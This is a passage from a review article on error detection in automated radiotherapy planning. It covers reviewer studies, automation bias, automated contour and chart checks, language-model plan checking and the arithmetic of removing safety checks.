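Physicists found bad normalisation the hardest error to detect, catching it 25% of the time without the checklist and 75% with it. Residents struggled most with target coverage that didn't match the intended prescription, which only one of the six with a checklist noticed. Nealon and colleagues suggest that residents have less experience in judging targets based on lymph node regions, which are hard to see on a scan. Both groups were best at catching errors in the isocentre and the reference point, which the Assistant's plan report displays clearly.

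Practice probably explains part of the physicists' improvement. They all reviewed without the checklist first, so by the second round they knew the Assistant's reports and had already reviewed ten of its plans. Nealon and colleagues avoided this problem with the residents by randomly assigning them to groups. But some people in the checklist group dropped out, and those who stayed may have been more diligent. The difference between the resident groups was also not statistically significant (p = 0.08), and one of the figures behind it is doubtful. The paper gives the average without a checklist as 2.9 errors per resident, but 21 errors among eight residents is 2.6. A checklist very likely helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The paper also doesn't report how often reviewers wrongly flagged a sound plan.

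*Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* describes a test of the Assistant's earlier approval steps, in which participants did not know there were errors to find. Five radiation therapists each reviewed 15 CT scans containing three errors, and four of them responded correctly to all three. The fifth pointed out every error aloud but was distracted and approved the scans anyway.

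The physicists did much worse on the contour approval test. The first found one of two errors. The team then discovered a software bug and started again with a single error, a cervical CTV from which they had deleted ten slices. The other three physicists missed it, though the gap was visible to anyone who scrolled through the images. They rated their confidence with the system at 4 out of 5 on average.

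One error and three reviewers are too few to establish a rate, but the physicists' explanations are useful. They had to upload a file, match the names of structures and approve the contours, and they saw this mainly as a way to move the case along. Several said they weren't comfortable questioning a physician's target. They also had to check the contours in a long PDF instead of in the planning system. A hospital could list this step as a human check and get no protection from it, because the reviewer believes that checking targets is someone else's job.

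Better form design can help reviewers catch errors. When a service request form showed lymph node regions in one condensed list, two of four oncology residents failed to notice that it named the wrong regions. The developers then rearranged the form by side of the body, and five other residents all caught the error.

### The margin study

All these planted errors leave a visible trace in the plan or the paperwork. Court and colleagues tested an error that leaves very little trace, a wrong PTV margin entered before a fully automated run. Their study is the closest test so far of whether a physicist can make up for the missing checkpoints in such a workflow.

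The end-to-end prototype planned 20 prostate cases. Ten were typical patients from the researchers' own clinic, and ten came from a public collection of unusual anatomy, so that the reviewers would have things to find besides the planted errors. Five cases contained planted errors. Three had a margin of only 3 mm, one had a prescription of 66 Gy instead of 60 Gy, and one had both.

Five physicists from MD Anderson, with three months to ten years of experience, reviewed the plans in RayStation. They had the planning directive with the correct doses and margins, and were told to assume a physician had already reviewed each plan. They did not have the service request form, where they could have read the wrong margin directly. Court and colleagues left it out because they expect many reviewers in ordinary practice won't look at it.

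The physicists did fairly well on prescriptions, catching probably about 70% of the wrong ones and flagging none of the correct ones. The abstract gives a detection rate of 80%, but this doesn't match the rest of the paper. In the list of cases, the first ten plans include one wrong prescription, which four physicists caught, and the second ten include one, which three caught, for a total of seven out of ten (70%). The results section instead reports two wrong prescriptions in the second set. On that count, the reported catches come to 10 of 15 (67%), and the total reaches 80% only if the other two physicists each found one of the two.

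Results for the margins were much worse. Two physicists never commented on a margin, so they missed all four errors. The other three caught all four but also rejected many correct margins. The first 20 plans included 16 with correct margins, which makes it possible to work out the number of false alarms from the published specificities:

| Physicist | Wrong margins caught | Correct margins flagged | Specificity | Chance of catching all four by flagging as many plans at random |
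|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 14 of 16 | 13% | 63% |
| B | 4 of 4 | 11 of 16 | 31% | 28% |
| C | 4 of 4 | 6 of 16 | 63% | 4% |
| D and E | 0 of 4 | 0 of 16 | – | – |

The last column makes the perfect detection less impressive. Physicist A flagged 18 of the 20 plans, and a random pick of 18 would include all four bad ones 63% of the time. Only physicist C's result is hard to explain by chance, and even C's performance would be difficult to use in a clinic. If one plan in 100 had a wrong margin, a physicist who performed like C would flag that plan and about 37 sound ones.

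The way the physicists checked the margins helps explain their mistakes. Two measured them by hand with an on-screen ruler, which is awkward because a margin extends in three dimensions and some of the structures are small. The third recreated the expansion in RayStation, but different planning systems produce slightly different shapes from the same margin. The physicists also commented on contour quality, unmet dose limits and an artificial hip with the wrong density, so they weren't simply careless.

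Court and colleagues tried two ways to help reviewers check margins. In the second ten plans, the name of each PTV ended in "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin", but the reviewers seem to have paid little attention to these labels. For a third round, the team had reviewers recheck the first ten plans with a reference outline added 5 mm outside the CTV. Specificity did not improve. This was a weak test, because the directive's prostate margin isn't 5 mm in any direction, so even a correct PTV wouldn't have matched the outline. One physicist who had previously ignored margins began flagging them, but only after the subject had come up.

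These misses would matter for patients, because the plans with 3 mm margins gave the correct PTVs too little dose. In a discussion afterwards, the participants proposed remedies and ranked them by how well they expected each to work:

1. default margins set by each hospital, so that users rarely type one;
2. an alert when a user changes a default;
3. a checklist of high-risk items;
4. software that verifies the margin in the hospital's own planning system;
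5. training that warns users how hard margins are to check;
6. warnings in the user guide.

The developers are adding the first two to the Assistant. Defaults should prevent most typing mistakes, but nobody has tested any of these proposals against margin errors.

The study involved only five physicists from one institution and four wrong margins, and it left out oncologists and therapists. Court and colleagues argue that a larger test would be unlikely to change the conclusion, which seems right if the conclusion is that hospitals can't rely on this review to catch wrong margins. But the detection rates could easily differ elsewhere, particularly where physicists routinely compare the request form with the directive.

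### Starting from the machine's answer

Participants in these tests worked with automated plans for a few hours or days. A department that uses them for years may review them less well, partly because of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a starting value, even a bad one. A doctor correcting a contour starts from the software's outline instead of drawing one from the scan.

*Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* (Guberina, Khouya and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with 13 physicians at University Hospital Essen. The team took scans from bladder cancer treatments and used different programs to carry the target outline over from one scan to a later one. They picked 13 short stretches of outline where two of the programs disagreed by more than 5 mm. Each stretch lay near a landmark such as the pubic bone, so the team could work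 out where the outline belonged. The physicians corrected the outlines without knowing which program had made them.

There were 169 comparisons between a better and a worse starting outline, one for each of 13 physicians on each of 13 stretches. In 151 of them (89%), the worse outline was still worse after correction. On average, about 70% of the original error remained, so an outline that started 10 mm off ended up about 7 mm off. The most effective physician left 43% of the error, and the least effective removed none of it on average. Physicians with more than two years of contouring experience left 12 to 13 percentage points less of the error than the beginners.

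Combining the reviewers' work helped little. When the team merged all 13 physicians' corrections into a consensus outline, about 62% of the error remained. Reviewers who correct the same wrong outline tend to leave it wrong in the same direction, so their agreement is poor evidence that the outline is correct.

The 70% applies to places that Guberina and colleagues selected because the programs' outlines differed there, and most of an ordinary outline is easier. Some physicians may also have left an outline alone because they couldn't see the true boundary on the scan. The experiment doesn't show automation bias in the strict sense, which is checking a machine's work less carefully than a person's, although Guberina and colleagues use that term. Showing it would have required a group who believed that a colleague had drawn the outlines. The experiment does show that the quality of a corrected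 outline depends heavily on the quality of the automatic one.

Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, found something similar on a smaller scale. Two oncologists outlined 15 prostate patients by hand and later corrected software outlines of the same patients. The overlap between the two doctors' targets, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.78 when they drew by hand to 0.89 when they corrected the software, probably because they had started from the same outline. But the corrected targets were generally no closer to an expert panel's outline than the hand-drawn ones. Arjmandi and colleagues suspect automation bias but did not measure it directly.

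The clearest evidence of people deferring to a machine comes from mammography. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

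The size of this effect may not carry over to radiotherapy, because a mammogram rating is a single judgement, while a reviewer of a plan has many separate things to check. But as in the mammogram case, reviewers will see good planning software be right many times before it is wrong.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

People also miss things more often when those things are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, keeping the share of all cases with cancer to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Later, six of the same 14 radiologists read all 100 cases in one session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic.

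The two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer, since one was a busy clinic and the other a laboratory session. Evans and colleagues argue that readers would, if anything, have been more motivated when they believed they were assessing real patients. Laboratory experiments on visual search have repeatedly found the same effect of rarity. But checking a plan involves comparing numbers and records as well as looking at images, and nobody has shown that rarity affects both kinds of work equally.

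Serious errors in radiotherapy are rare. *Validation of a Novel Data-Driven Algorithm to Detect Atypical Prescriptions* cites one study that found 12 prescription errors in 5,635 treatments and another that found 7 in 1,262. At the first rate, a physicist who checks 500 plans a year would see about one prescription error. In Nealon and colleagues' test, half the plans contained an error. The true rates are probably higher than the cited ones, but far below 50%.

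Small errors are far more common. *Development and evaluation of an automated report‐based chart checking tool* describes a clinic where software-assisted checks found errors in contours, prescriptions or directives at rates of about 40% to 60%, depending on the oncologist. Reviewers therefore find many errors, but this gives them little practice at catching the rare ones that could seriously harm a patient.

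Planted-error studies therefore probably overstate how well people review plans in daily work. In the mammography study, rarity raised the miss rate from 12% to 30%. Physicists using a checklist also missed 12% of planted errors, so the same increase would mean they miss about 30% of real ones. There is no evidence that the same increase applies to physicists, so this is only a rough guide to how large the problem could be. The objection applies less to Talcott and colleagues' study because they hid the errors among real cases, and reviewers there initially caught 33% of them.

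Better software would make errors rarer still, and reviewers might then catch a smaller share of them. Treatment could still become safer. Suppose 50 plans in 1,000 contain a serious error and reviewers catch 80% of them, so ten get through. If new software cuts the errors to five and reviewers then catch only 60%, two get through. The danger is that a hospital will drop other checks because it assumes reviewers still catch 80%, or that the new software will make certain errors more common, such as a target that is consistently too small.

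### Loss of skill

A reviewer who no longer draws contours or designs plans may lose the knowledge needed to judge them. Nearly half of the respondents in *Contouring in transition* worried that automatic contouring would weaken residents' understanding of anatomy on scans. That is opinion, and there is little direct evidence from radiotherapy. The modest effect of experience in Guberina and colleagues' study suggests that contouring practice helps people correct contours, and software takes away much of that practice.

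The best-known evidence comes from a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion* discusses. The doctors in the study had begun to use AI that points out possible growths. In examinations without the AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. Because the study compared two periods, changes in patients or workload could account for some of the drop.

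AI may affect trainees differently. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI later did better on quality measures than those who had learned without it. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so individual differences could easily explain the result. Still, it is a reason to doubt that AI always weakens skills. Trainees may learn more from software that shows them where to look than from software that delivers a finished contour.

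### Practice with planted errors

Johnson, Schubert and colleagues (2024) point out in *AAPM WGPE report 394* that a physicist may check several plans before meeting a significant problem. AAPM's *Simulated Error Training for the Physics Plan Review* provides the missing examples in mock charts with images, contours and dose. Physicists review five charts, compare their findings with an answer key, and then consider whether anything else in their clinic would have caught each error they missed.

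In the workshop survey, 96% of respondents agreed that the mock cases were an effective training tool. The survey didn't test whether respondents caught more errors afterwards.

Clinics could also plant errors in the daily workload, as airports do by projecting images of weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested the principle on 102 students who searched for a letter T that rarely appeared among Ls. Extra trials with a T, followed by feedback, made the students better at finding the other Ts. In a further experiment with two different targets, detection improved mainly for the one that appeared more often in the extra trials.

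If this applies to plan review, planted errors will mostly help physicists find errors of the same kind. The AAPM based its mock charts on a risk assessment that, according to Nealon and colleagues, predates the current wave of automation. Departments with fully automated workflows would need to plant their own errors, such as a mistyped margin or a target that stops a few millimetres short. They would also need a reliable way to keep the planted plans from reaching a patient. Nealon and colleagues planned to include this kind of practice in training for the Radiation Planning Assistant. New users would review test plans and receive further training if they missed any errors.

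## Can automated checks do the work of human ones?

Automated checks already catch some errors better than people do. A program compares the five-hundredth pair of numbers as reliably as the first, however rare the errors are. But it needs a trustworthy reference to compare the plan with, and when the error is a wrong target or a mistyped margin, there often isn't one.

### What the checks compare

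Most automated checks make one of five comparisons.

| Comparison | How it works | Errors it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| A second algorithm against the first | Two programs do the same task by different methods, and a disagreement sends the plan to a person | Mistakes that both programs make |
| A value against its expected range | A rule lists the normal values for a setting, such as the field size | Wrong values inside the range |
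| The plan against the prescription record | Software reads the dose, sessions and beam settings from two systems and lists the differences | A wrong prescription that both systems contain |
| A recalculated dose against the planned one | Another program calculates the dose from the finished plan | Wrong contours, margins or prescription |
| The delivered beam against the plan | A detector measures the beam, or software reads the machine's record of each session | Any error already in the plan |

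The recalculation is useful only if it is independent. According to *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026), American guidance recommends using a separate algorithm and separate data to verify every calculation of monitor units before treatment. If both programs use beam data that are 3% wrong, their doses will agree. Separate data would expose the error, but a clinic that accepts discrepancies of up to 5% might still approve the plan.

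Comparing the delivered beam with the plan catches a collimator leaf that sticks or a file that changed in transfer, but it isn't a strong check on the whole process. *Combining automatic plan integrity check (APIC) with standard plan document* (Xia, LaHurd and colleagues, 2020) cites an analysis by Ford and colleagues in which pre-treatment measurement, like most single checks, was less than 50% effective at catching errors.

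Whether an automated check would catch the wrong PTV margins that physicists missed depends on what it compares them with. A range check would pass a 3 mm margin because some clinics use one. A program that measured the distance between CTV and PTV and compared it with the margin in the hospital's directive would do better. Court and colleagues think it reasonable to expect two planning systems to agree on an expansion to within 1 mm, and the planted margins were 3 mm too small in most directions. With a 1 mm tolerance, the program should therefore detect the error, except towards the rectum, where it was only 1 mm. Nobody has tested this yet. If the program took the margin from the request form instead of the directive, it would miss a mistake the user had made on the form, because the plan would contain the same mistake.

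### The checks around the early Radiation Planning Assistant

Kisling and colleagues designed one of the first sets of checks for a fully automated planning system. Three physicists and an oncologist mapped the Assistant's process for cervical cancer, and the physicists listed 68 ways it could fail and 113 causes of those failures. Six physicists at four centres in South Africa and Botswana confirmed that the list suited their clinics. The team then added three kinds of check to the clinic's usual reviews.

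The most elaborate checks independently repeated the software's own steps, including the search for the skin markers that show the isocentre. The system also outlined the body twice, designed the beam edges twice, and sent the finished plan to separate software for a second dose calculation. It checked that the scan showed a pelvis and not a head by aligning the scan with a whole-body CT.

The next checks were simple comparisons with expected values. The field size had to lie within the range seen in earlier patients, and the collimator, which shapes the beam, always had to be at 0 degrees. Finally, the system guided staff through manual checks. For example, they had to confirm that the CT covered enough of the patient before they could approve it.

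At least one of these checks applied to 79 of the 113 causes. The team's risk scores fell as follows:

| Risk measure | Without the added checks | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk number | 91 | 68 |
| Highest risk number | 504 | 315 |
| Causes scoring 200 or more | 15 | 7 |
| Average among the 22 most severe causes | 146 | 113 |

The improvement rests on assumptions about how well the checks work. The team rated each check as very, moderately or somewhat effective, and assumed it would miss 20%, 50% or 80%, respectively, of the failures that had previously gone unnoticed. For a failure that goes unnoticed 15% of the time, a very effective check would lower that rate to 3%, but a moderately effective one would lower it only to 7.5%. No experiment tested whether the ratings were right. The estimates of how often the software failed were sounder, because the team had run it on about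 500 scans, but most of the listed failures never occurred in those runs, so the physicists had to guess their frequency.

Some risks didn't change. The risk that a physician approves a plan without reviewing it properly scored 300 both before and after, and rose from fourth to second in the ranking as other risks fell. The team gave this failure the worst possible detectability score. Software can record that a doctor clicked "approve", but the click doesn't show how carefully the doctor reviewed the plan.

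Varian and the company behind the second dose calculation helped fund the work, but the paper's recommendations still include manual review by physicians and physicists, and training in what can go wrong.

### Checking contours without a person

Kisling's team could compare beam edges with bones. Arc treatments depend on soft-tissue contours, which have no such simple reference, so developers have tried to build one.

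Chow describes a workflow by Jones and colleagues in which two separately trained networks each outline the patient. Software measures how far the two sets of outlines differ, and a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, predicts whether they are good enough for planning. But both networks can make the same mistakes. *Evaluation and failure analysis of four commercial deep learning‐based autosegmentation software* (2025) found fragmented outlines, errors on scans taken with contrast dye, and organ outlines that extended well into neighbouring organs. A simple rule can detect a fragmented outline, but if contrast dye causes errors in both networks, they may draw the same wrong outline.

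Another approach is to train a network to judge contours and estimate the uncertainty of its judgments. Yan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-based multi-organ contour quality assurance with uncertainty estimation*, did this for prostate patients treated on a machine with a built-in MRI scanner. Working one slice at a time, the network classifies each contour 30 times as acceptable or in need of revision, with a random 10% of the connections in its final layers switched off each time. The program accepts the verdict if the average of the 30 answers is close to a clear yes or no, but a person has to check the contour if the average is near the middle.

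The cut-off for "near the middle" determines how much manual review remains. With a cut-off meant to catch 98% of bad outlines, only 3.2% of prostate slices went to a person because the network was unsure. Yan's team wanted a stricter setting for the prostate because it is the treatment target. A cut-off that caught every bad prostate slice in the test sent 33.9% of slices to manual review.

The method by Poel and colleagues checks whether a contour error would matter. A separate network outlines the same organ, and the program measures how far the two outlines differ. A dose-prediction network then estimates the dose to the organ. The program measures how much the dose figures change when it enlarges or shrinks the outline by a few millimetres, and compares the figures with the organ's limit. It gives each measure zero, one or three points and sends any outline with a total of three or more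 to a reviewer. It doesn't tell the reviewer why, because the two networks can be wrong and an incorrect explanation might mislead.

| Check | Bad outlines caught | Other outlines flagged | How the bad outlines arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues, all structures | 96.9% | about 9% | Software shifted or distorted approved ones |
| Yan and colleagues, prostate only | 97.3% | about 16% | Same |
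| Poel and colleagues, organs near brain tumours | 96% | about 44% | Researchers altered correct ones by hand |

I calculated the false-alarm rates from the published results. False alarms matter more in practice than in these tests because most real outlines are fine, whereas half of Yan's test slices were bad. If only one prostate slice in 20 were bad, about three quarters of the flags would be false alarms. Poel's method still saves some work, since it let reviewers skip 190 of 507 outlines, though seven of those 190 needed attention.

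The detection rates are probably optimistic because the researchers created the test errors themselves. Poel and colleagues cite an earlier method that caught 94% of deliberately introduced errors, but only 85% of other major errors and 37% of minor ones. Yan's artificial errors also moved the outline by whole pixels, each 3 mm wide. The automated targets at Heidelberg were about 2 mm smaller in radius than the oncologists', so Yan's test doesn't show whether the network would detect a shortfall of that size.

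Poel's method doesn't check targets. Its dose prediction assumes the PTV is correct, so if the PTV is wrong, the program evaluates every organ using a dose meant for the wrong place.

A consistent shortfall may be easier to find across many patients than in one. *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy* distinguishes checks on individual cases from routine monitoring of a network's output over time. A clinic could track whether doctors keep enlarging the automatic target at its lower end. This only works while doctors correct targets carefully. If they accept whatever the software draws, the lack of recorded corrections will make the network look accurate even if it isn't.

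### What plan-checking software has changed in clinics

Software that compares records has been in ordinary use the longest. In 2015 the Cleveland Clinic introduced a program that planners must run before they can finish a plan. It warns them if, for example, the beams don't share an isocentre or the couch might hit the machine. Xia and colleagues counted the planning errors that therapists reported after their first look at each chart. The rate fell from 3.4% of plans in 2013–2014 to 1.5% in 2015–2018, and serious errors and near misses fell from 0.6% to 0.1%.

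This is encouraging, but we can't credit it all to the program, because the clinic was also using checklists and introducing standard plan reports. The count includes only errors that therapists noticed and reported, and a wrong target would rarely be among them. The program grew from 15 checks to 27 as staff discovered new kinds of error, so someone had to find each new kind by other means before the software could check for it.

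A newer program compares more than 50 items in about ten seconds. *Development and evaluation of an automated report‐based chart checking tool* reports that the program found at least one error in 48.6% of 463 plans awaiting a physicist's review, and in 37.1% of 159 plans that had already passed one. Because these were different plans, the difference doesn't measure how many errors the physicists caught.

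Most of the errors were minor. In many cases, staff had scheduled two kinds of positioning image when the doctor had ordered one. When the developers added a check for imaging orders, the share of plans with an error rose from about 25% to about 55%, so the measured error rate depends heavily on what the program checks. But the program also helped uncover problems with isocentres, beam arrangements and contours, and staff had to replan treatment for five patients.

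The physicists caught many of the severe errors, such as a wrong dose or number of sessions, but mistakes in couch shifts and gaps in contours still got through. In the hazard test of the Radiation Planning Assistant, three physicists approved a target with ten slices missing. A program that checks whether an outline is continuous should catch such gaps every time.

The case for software is stronger after treatment starts because of the amount of data to check. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Developing an automatic treatment record review system for quality assurance*, used software to compare the machine's records with the plans for 76,651 sessions at a Beijing cancer hospital. The software took 3.9 seconds per record, and a physicist took 282. At the hospital's average of 574 sessions a day, the software would need 37 minutes to check a day's records, and physicists would need 45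 hours.

The software found an average of 21 anomalies a day, including all 13 that physicists found. Huang's team reports that this difference was not statistically significant, but the test seems to have used the figures for one average day instead of the six-month totals. The counts are also uncertain because the paper gives an overall anomaly rate of 0.76%, which would be about four a day. Few of the anomalies were dangerous. The hospital has only one or two incidents a year, so six months of data can't show whether the software prevents them.

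### Language models as checkers

Fixed rules catch only the errors that somebody anticipated. Language models might catch others, since they can read notes and follow unfamiliar calculations.

The best current models are very good at checking single calculations. Nusrat planted errors in half of a set of worked calculations, such as the monitor units for one beam, and gave the set to 12 models. Five models caught at least 96.7% of the errors and wrongly flagged at most 4% of the correct calculations, whether they saw the full working or only the result. But most of the errors were large. A simple program that flagged unusual results without calculating anything would have caught 37% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the correct results.

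A follow-up test shows why a language model's second opinion may not be independent. Radiation weakens with the square of the distance from its source. If a machine's output is specified for a point slightly further away than the isocentre, the calculation needs a correction, and omitting it raises the dose by 3.0% to 6.5%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 omitted it in all 20 of its own calculations. When shown only a colleague's result, it accepted all 20 wrong answers and rejected 19 of the 20 right ones. The stronger Claude Opus 5.5 included the correction in all its own calculations but accepted six of the 20 wrong answers. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon rejected all 20. Nusrat chose this error after seeing the main results, so the test doesn't show how common such failures are.

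None of the planted errors was in the inputs. A model that is given a dose of 66 Gy instead of 60 Gy can check the arithmetic correctly and still approve the wrong dose.

Nusrat and Thind (2026), in *OpenGray*, tested whether software detects that a planning request is impossible, which is closer to a plan check. In some requests, the written limits contradicted each other. In others, the conflict arose because the target overlapped the jawbone. Suppose the two share 100 voxels, and the goals allow 30 target voxels to get too little dose and 40 jawbone voxels to get too much. Each shared voxel must get either too little dose for the target or too much for the jawbone, but the goals allow only 70 such voxels in total, so no plan can meet both.

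OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra recognised nearly all the written contradictions. But it referred only 50% of the overlap cases to a person when it reviewed the request before a conventional program made the plan, and 25% when it made the plan itself. Arithmetic checks the researchers wrote for this purpose caught nine of the ten cases. The sample is small, and Terra isn't the strongest model available. It was also instructed to call a request impossible only after demonstrating the conflict, which may have made it less likely to refer cases. Still, where a clinic can state a rule exactly, ordinary code is the safer choice.

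The same study examined 39 planning runs by SAGE, the agent for brain metastases. In four of them, one goal failed in all ten attempts. The model correctly identified the failing goals in every reply, but it had no way to stop and call in a person. An automated check offers little protection if the workflow continues regardless of the result.

Language models can also summarise other programs' checks. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Retrieval-Augmented Generation LLaMA-4 109B-based System*, built a system at the Mayo Clinic that ranks a plan against similar earlier ones and lists any dose limits it breaks. The model's reports agreed with the underlying programs 100% of the time, which shows that it passes on their results accurately. The team didn't test the system with planted errors or compare its ratings with clinicians' judgements. All the dose measures in its score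 are for healthy organs, so a plan for a target drawn too small would tend to score better than the correct plan.

### When the plan matches the wrong intention

Most of these programs test whether the plan matches what somebody entered or approved, but few test whether that was right for the patient. The ten-second chart checker left several items to people, including contour quality, the patient's treatment history, whether the planner used the correct scan, and whether the plan matches what the doctor intended.

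The target is the hardest of these to automate because there is often no agreed answer to check against. *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation* cites a study in which peer reviewers asked for changes to 38.5% of head and neck targets and judged that 22.5% of all cases needed major changes. A program trained on one group's approved targets would learn that group's preferences and might flag another group's reasonable outlines. *AI in Proton Therapy Treatment Planning* (2026) reports that clinics still rely heavily on physicians and dosimetrists to review automatic contours slice by slice.

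Developers can reply that other records usually contain evidence of what the doctor intended, and that software could look for it. If the consultation note describes a cancer in the left breast and the plan treats the right one, a program that reads both can stop the plan. Hoxha, Savjani and colleagues (2026) built one component of such a check, described in *Automated identification of radiotherapy treatment sites from unstructured physician notes*. They use the language model Llama 3.3 to identify the treatment site from a doctor's notes, because therapists had complained that scan orders were too vague. The same approach could help identify radiotherapy a patient has already had. Missing notes about earlier radiotherapy made up 72% of the errors in written directives that the chart-checking study found, and the information may well be somewhere in the patient's record.

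Checking against the patient's record is probably the most promising way to extend automated checks, but notes can be out of date, and staff may have copied the same mistake into several of them. This kind of check also can't catch a wrong decision that the doctor recorded accurately.

Fixed defaults are simpler. Court and colleagues propose hospital defaults for margins, which would also give software a trusted value to compare each entry with. A hospital could store its standard doses in the same way.

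But defaults may make a different error more likely. Kisling's team scored two ways of getting the prescription wrong. Changing the default when it should have stayed scored 162, while forgetting to change it scored 252, because the physicists thought forgetting was more common and harder to notice. An alert that appears whenever somebody changes a default interrupts doctors who are making deliberate exceptions, but it can't catch the second error because a doctor who forgets to change the default never sees the alert.

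Software that combined the two ideas could ask the doctor to confirm the dose when the notes mention earlier pelvic radiotherapy but the request still has the standard dose. That would catch some of the forgotten exceptions, though nobody has yet measured how many. It would help much less with the target contour, because a patient's notes may name the organ to treat but rarely describe where its edge lies on each slice.

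## How does the chance of an undetected error change when steps are chained and checks removed?

Removing a check that catches 70% of errors lets more than three times as many through, if nothing else changes. But in practice, the software may make fewer errors than the people it replaces, and the remaining reviewers may all miss the same errors. Nobody has measured some of the inputs to this calculation, so the main example uses invented numbers.

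### From one step to the whole chain

Suppose a workflow has n steps, and step i goes wrong in a share pᵢ of patients. A plan is free of errors only if every step goes right. If the steps err independently of each other:

P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If eight steps each fail independently in 1% of patients, 7.7% of patients will have at least one error. With a hundred steps that each fail in 0.1% of patients, this share is 9.5%. It is close to the sum of the steps' error rates when those rates are small, and it can never exceed that sum. If errors cluster in the same patients, such as men with unusual anatomy, fewer patients have an error but some have several.

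Checks stop many of these errors. Let d be a check's detection rate, the share it catches of the errors that get that far. For an error that occurs in a share p of patients and then faces m checks:

P(error reaches the patient) = p × (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) … (1 − dₘ)

In an invented example, contouring goes seriously wrong for 3% of 10,000 patients. A contour check before planning catches 70% of these errors, the oncologist's final review catches 50% of the rest, and the physicist catches 60% of those the oncologist misses.

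| Errors remaining | All three checks | No contour check | No contour check, weaker physicist review |
|---|---|---|---|
| After contouring | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| After the contour check | 90 | – | – |
| After the oncologist's final review | 45 | 150 | 150 |
| After the physicist's review | 18 | 60 | 120 |

Dropping the contour check raises the number of affected patients from 18 to 60. If the physicist also catches only 20% of what the oncologist missed, as in the last column, the number doubles to 120. With this weaker physicist review but the contour check still in place, 36 patients would be affected. The contour check therefore protects 42 patients when the later reviews are good and 84 when the physicist's review is weaker.

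Physicists use a similar scheme, the fault tree, to plan their checks. Kim, in *A standardized checklist is optimal for patients' chart check*, describes it as a flowchart of how errors lead to a wrong treatment, with a check assigned to stop each error. Kim argues that the physicist's checklist should be the list of errors assigned to the physicist's review. A hospital that wants to drop a check could list the errors assigned to it, then see which have no other safeguard.

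### The break-even rule

A better contouring program can make up for a missing check. Let R be the share of errors that all the later checks miss. With the contour check in place, p_old × (1 − d) × R of patients are affected, and without it, p_new × R. The two are equal when:

p_new = (1 − d) × p_old

In the example, the contouring error rate has to fall from 3% to 0.9% to break even. R cancels out if the later reviews stay equally good, so a hospital doesn't need to know how good they are. If they get worse, the software has to improve further. For example, if the physicist's detection rate drops from 60% to 20%, R doubles and the break-even error rate halves to 0.45%.

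If a check catches only 10% of errors, a small improvement in the software compensates for removing it, but removing a check that catches 90% requires a tenfold reduction in the software's error rate. An automated check can reduce the improvement needed. For example, if software errs in 1.5% of patients and a program then catches 40% of those errors, 0.9% of patients are left with an undetected error.

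The rule has to hold for each kind of error separately. Suppose 200 of the 300 errors are gross, such as missing slices, and 100 are targets drawn a few millimetres short. A contour check that catches 95% of the gross errors and 20% of the short targets catches 210 errors, or 70%. It leaves 10 gross errors and 80 short targets. New software that makes 60 gross errors and 30 short targets would have the same total of 90, but six times as many gross errors would reach the final reviewers.

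A hospital would also need evidence that the software has reached the break-even rate. By the rule of three, it would need about 330 consecutive patients without a serious contouring error to support a rate below 0.9%, and someone would have to check for those errors more carefully than in ordinary review.

### What seven checks could have caught

The best-known figures for combined checks come from Ford, Terezakis and colleagues (2012), in *Quality control quantification (QCQ)*. They analysed 4,407 incidents that staff at two academic clinics had reported voluntarily between 2007 and 2010. None had harmed a patient, but 292 could have caused serious harm, as rated on a scale from the French nuclear safety authority. The team judged which of 15 common checks could have detected each of these 292 incidents and each of 30 randomly chosen minor ones.

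The physicist's review of the plan before treatment could have detected 63% of the errors, and every other check less than 50%. A combination of seven checks reached 97%, and adding more brought no improvement. The best combination included the physicist's and the physician's plan reviews, a pause by the therapists before treatment, the weekly chart check, X-ray images of the treatment field, a measurement of the distance from the radiation source to the skin, checklists, and portal dosimetry, in which a detector behind the patient measures the radiation during treatment. Measuring the beam beforehand without a patient added very little.

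These percentages describe what the checks could have caught, not what they did catch. Later papers often blur the difference. Nealon and colleagues, for example, cite the study as showing that combined checks detected 97% of errors before they affected patients. Ford was more careful in Medical Xpress' *Combination of existing safety checks could greatly reduce radiotherapy errors* (2011), saying that a checklist works if it is used consistently and correctly, "which it often isn't". If physicists catch about two thirds of the errors they could see, as they did in mock charts, the 63% becomes about 42%.

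The 97% also depends on equipment that most clinics didn't have. Ford said in 2011 that fewer than 1% of clinics used portal dosimetry, mostly because they lacked the software and training. Estimates of how many errors portal dosimetry detects have also varied. An earlier analysis by the same group, *A Quantification of the Effectiveness of Standard QA Measures at Preventing Errors* (2011), put the rate at 83%, but the final paper puts every check except the physicist's review below 50%. The rate also depends on when the check is done. *Using eclipse scripting to fully automate in‐vivo image analysis* cites a study in which the same kind of detector could find 6% of reported incidents when used before treatment, 74% when used at the first session and 91% over all sessions, though by the last session the patient has already received the dose.

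### How much the checks overlap

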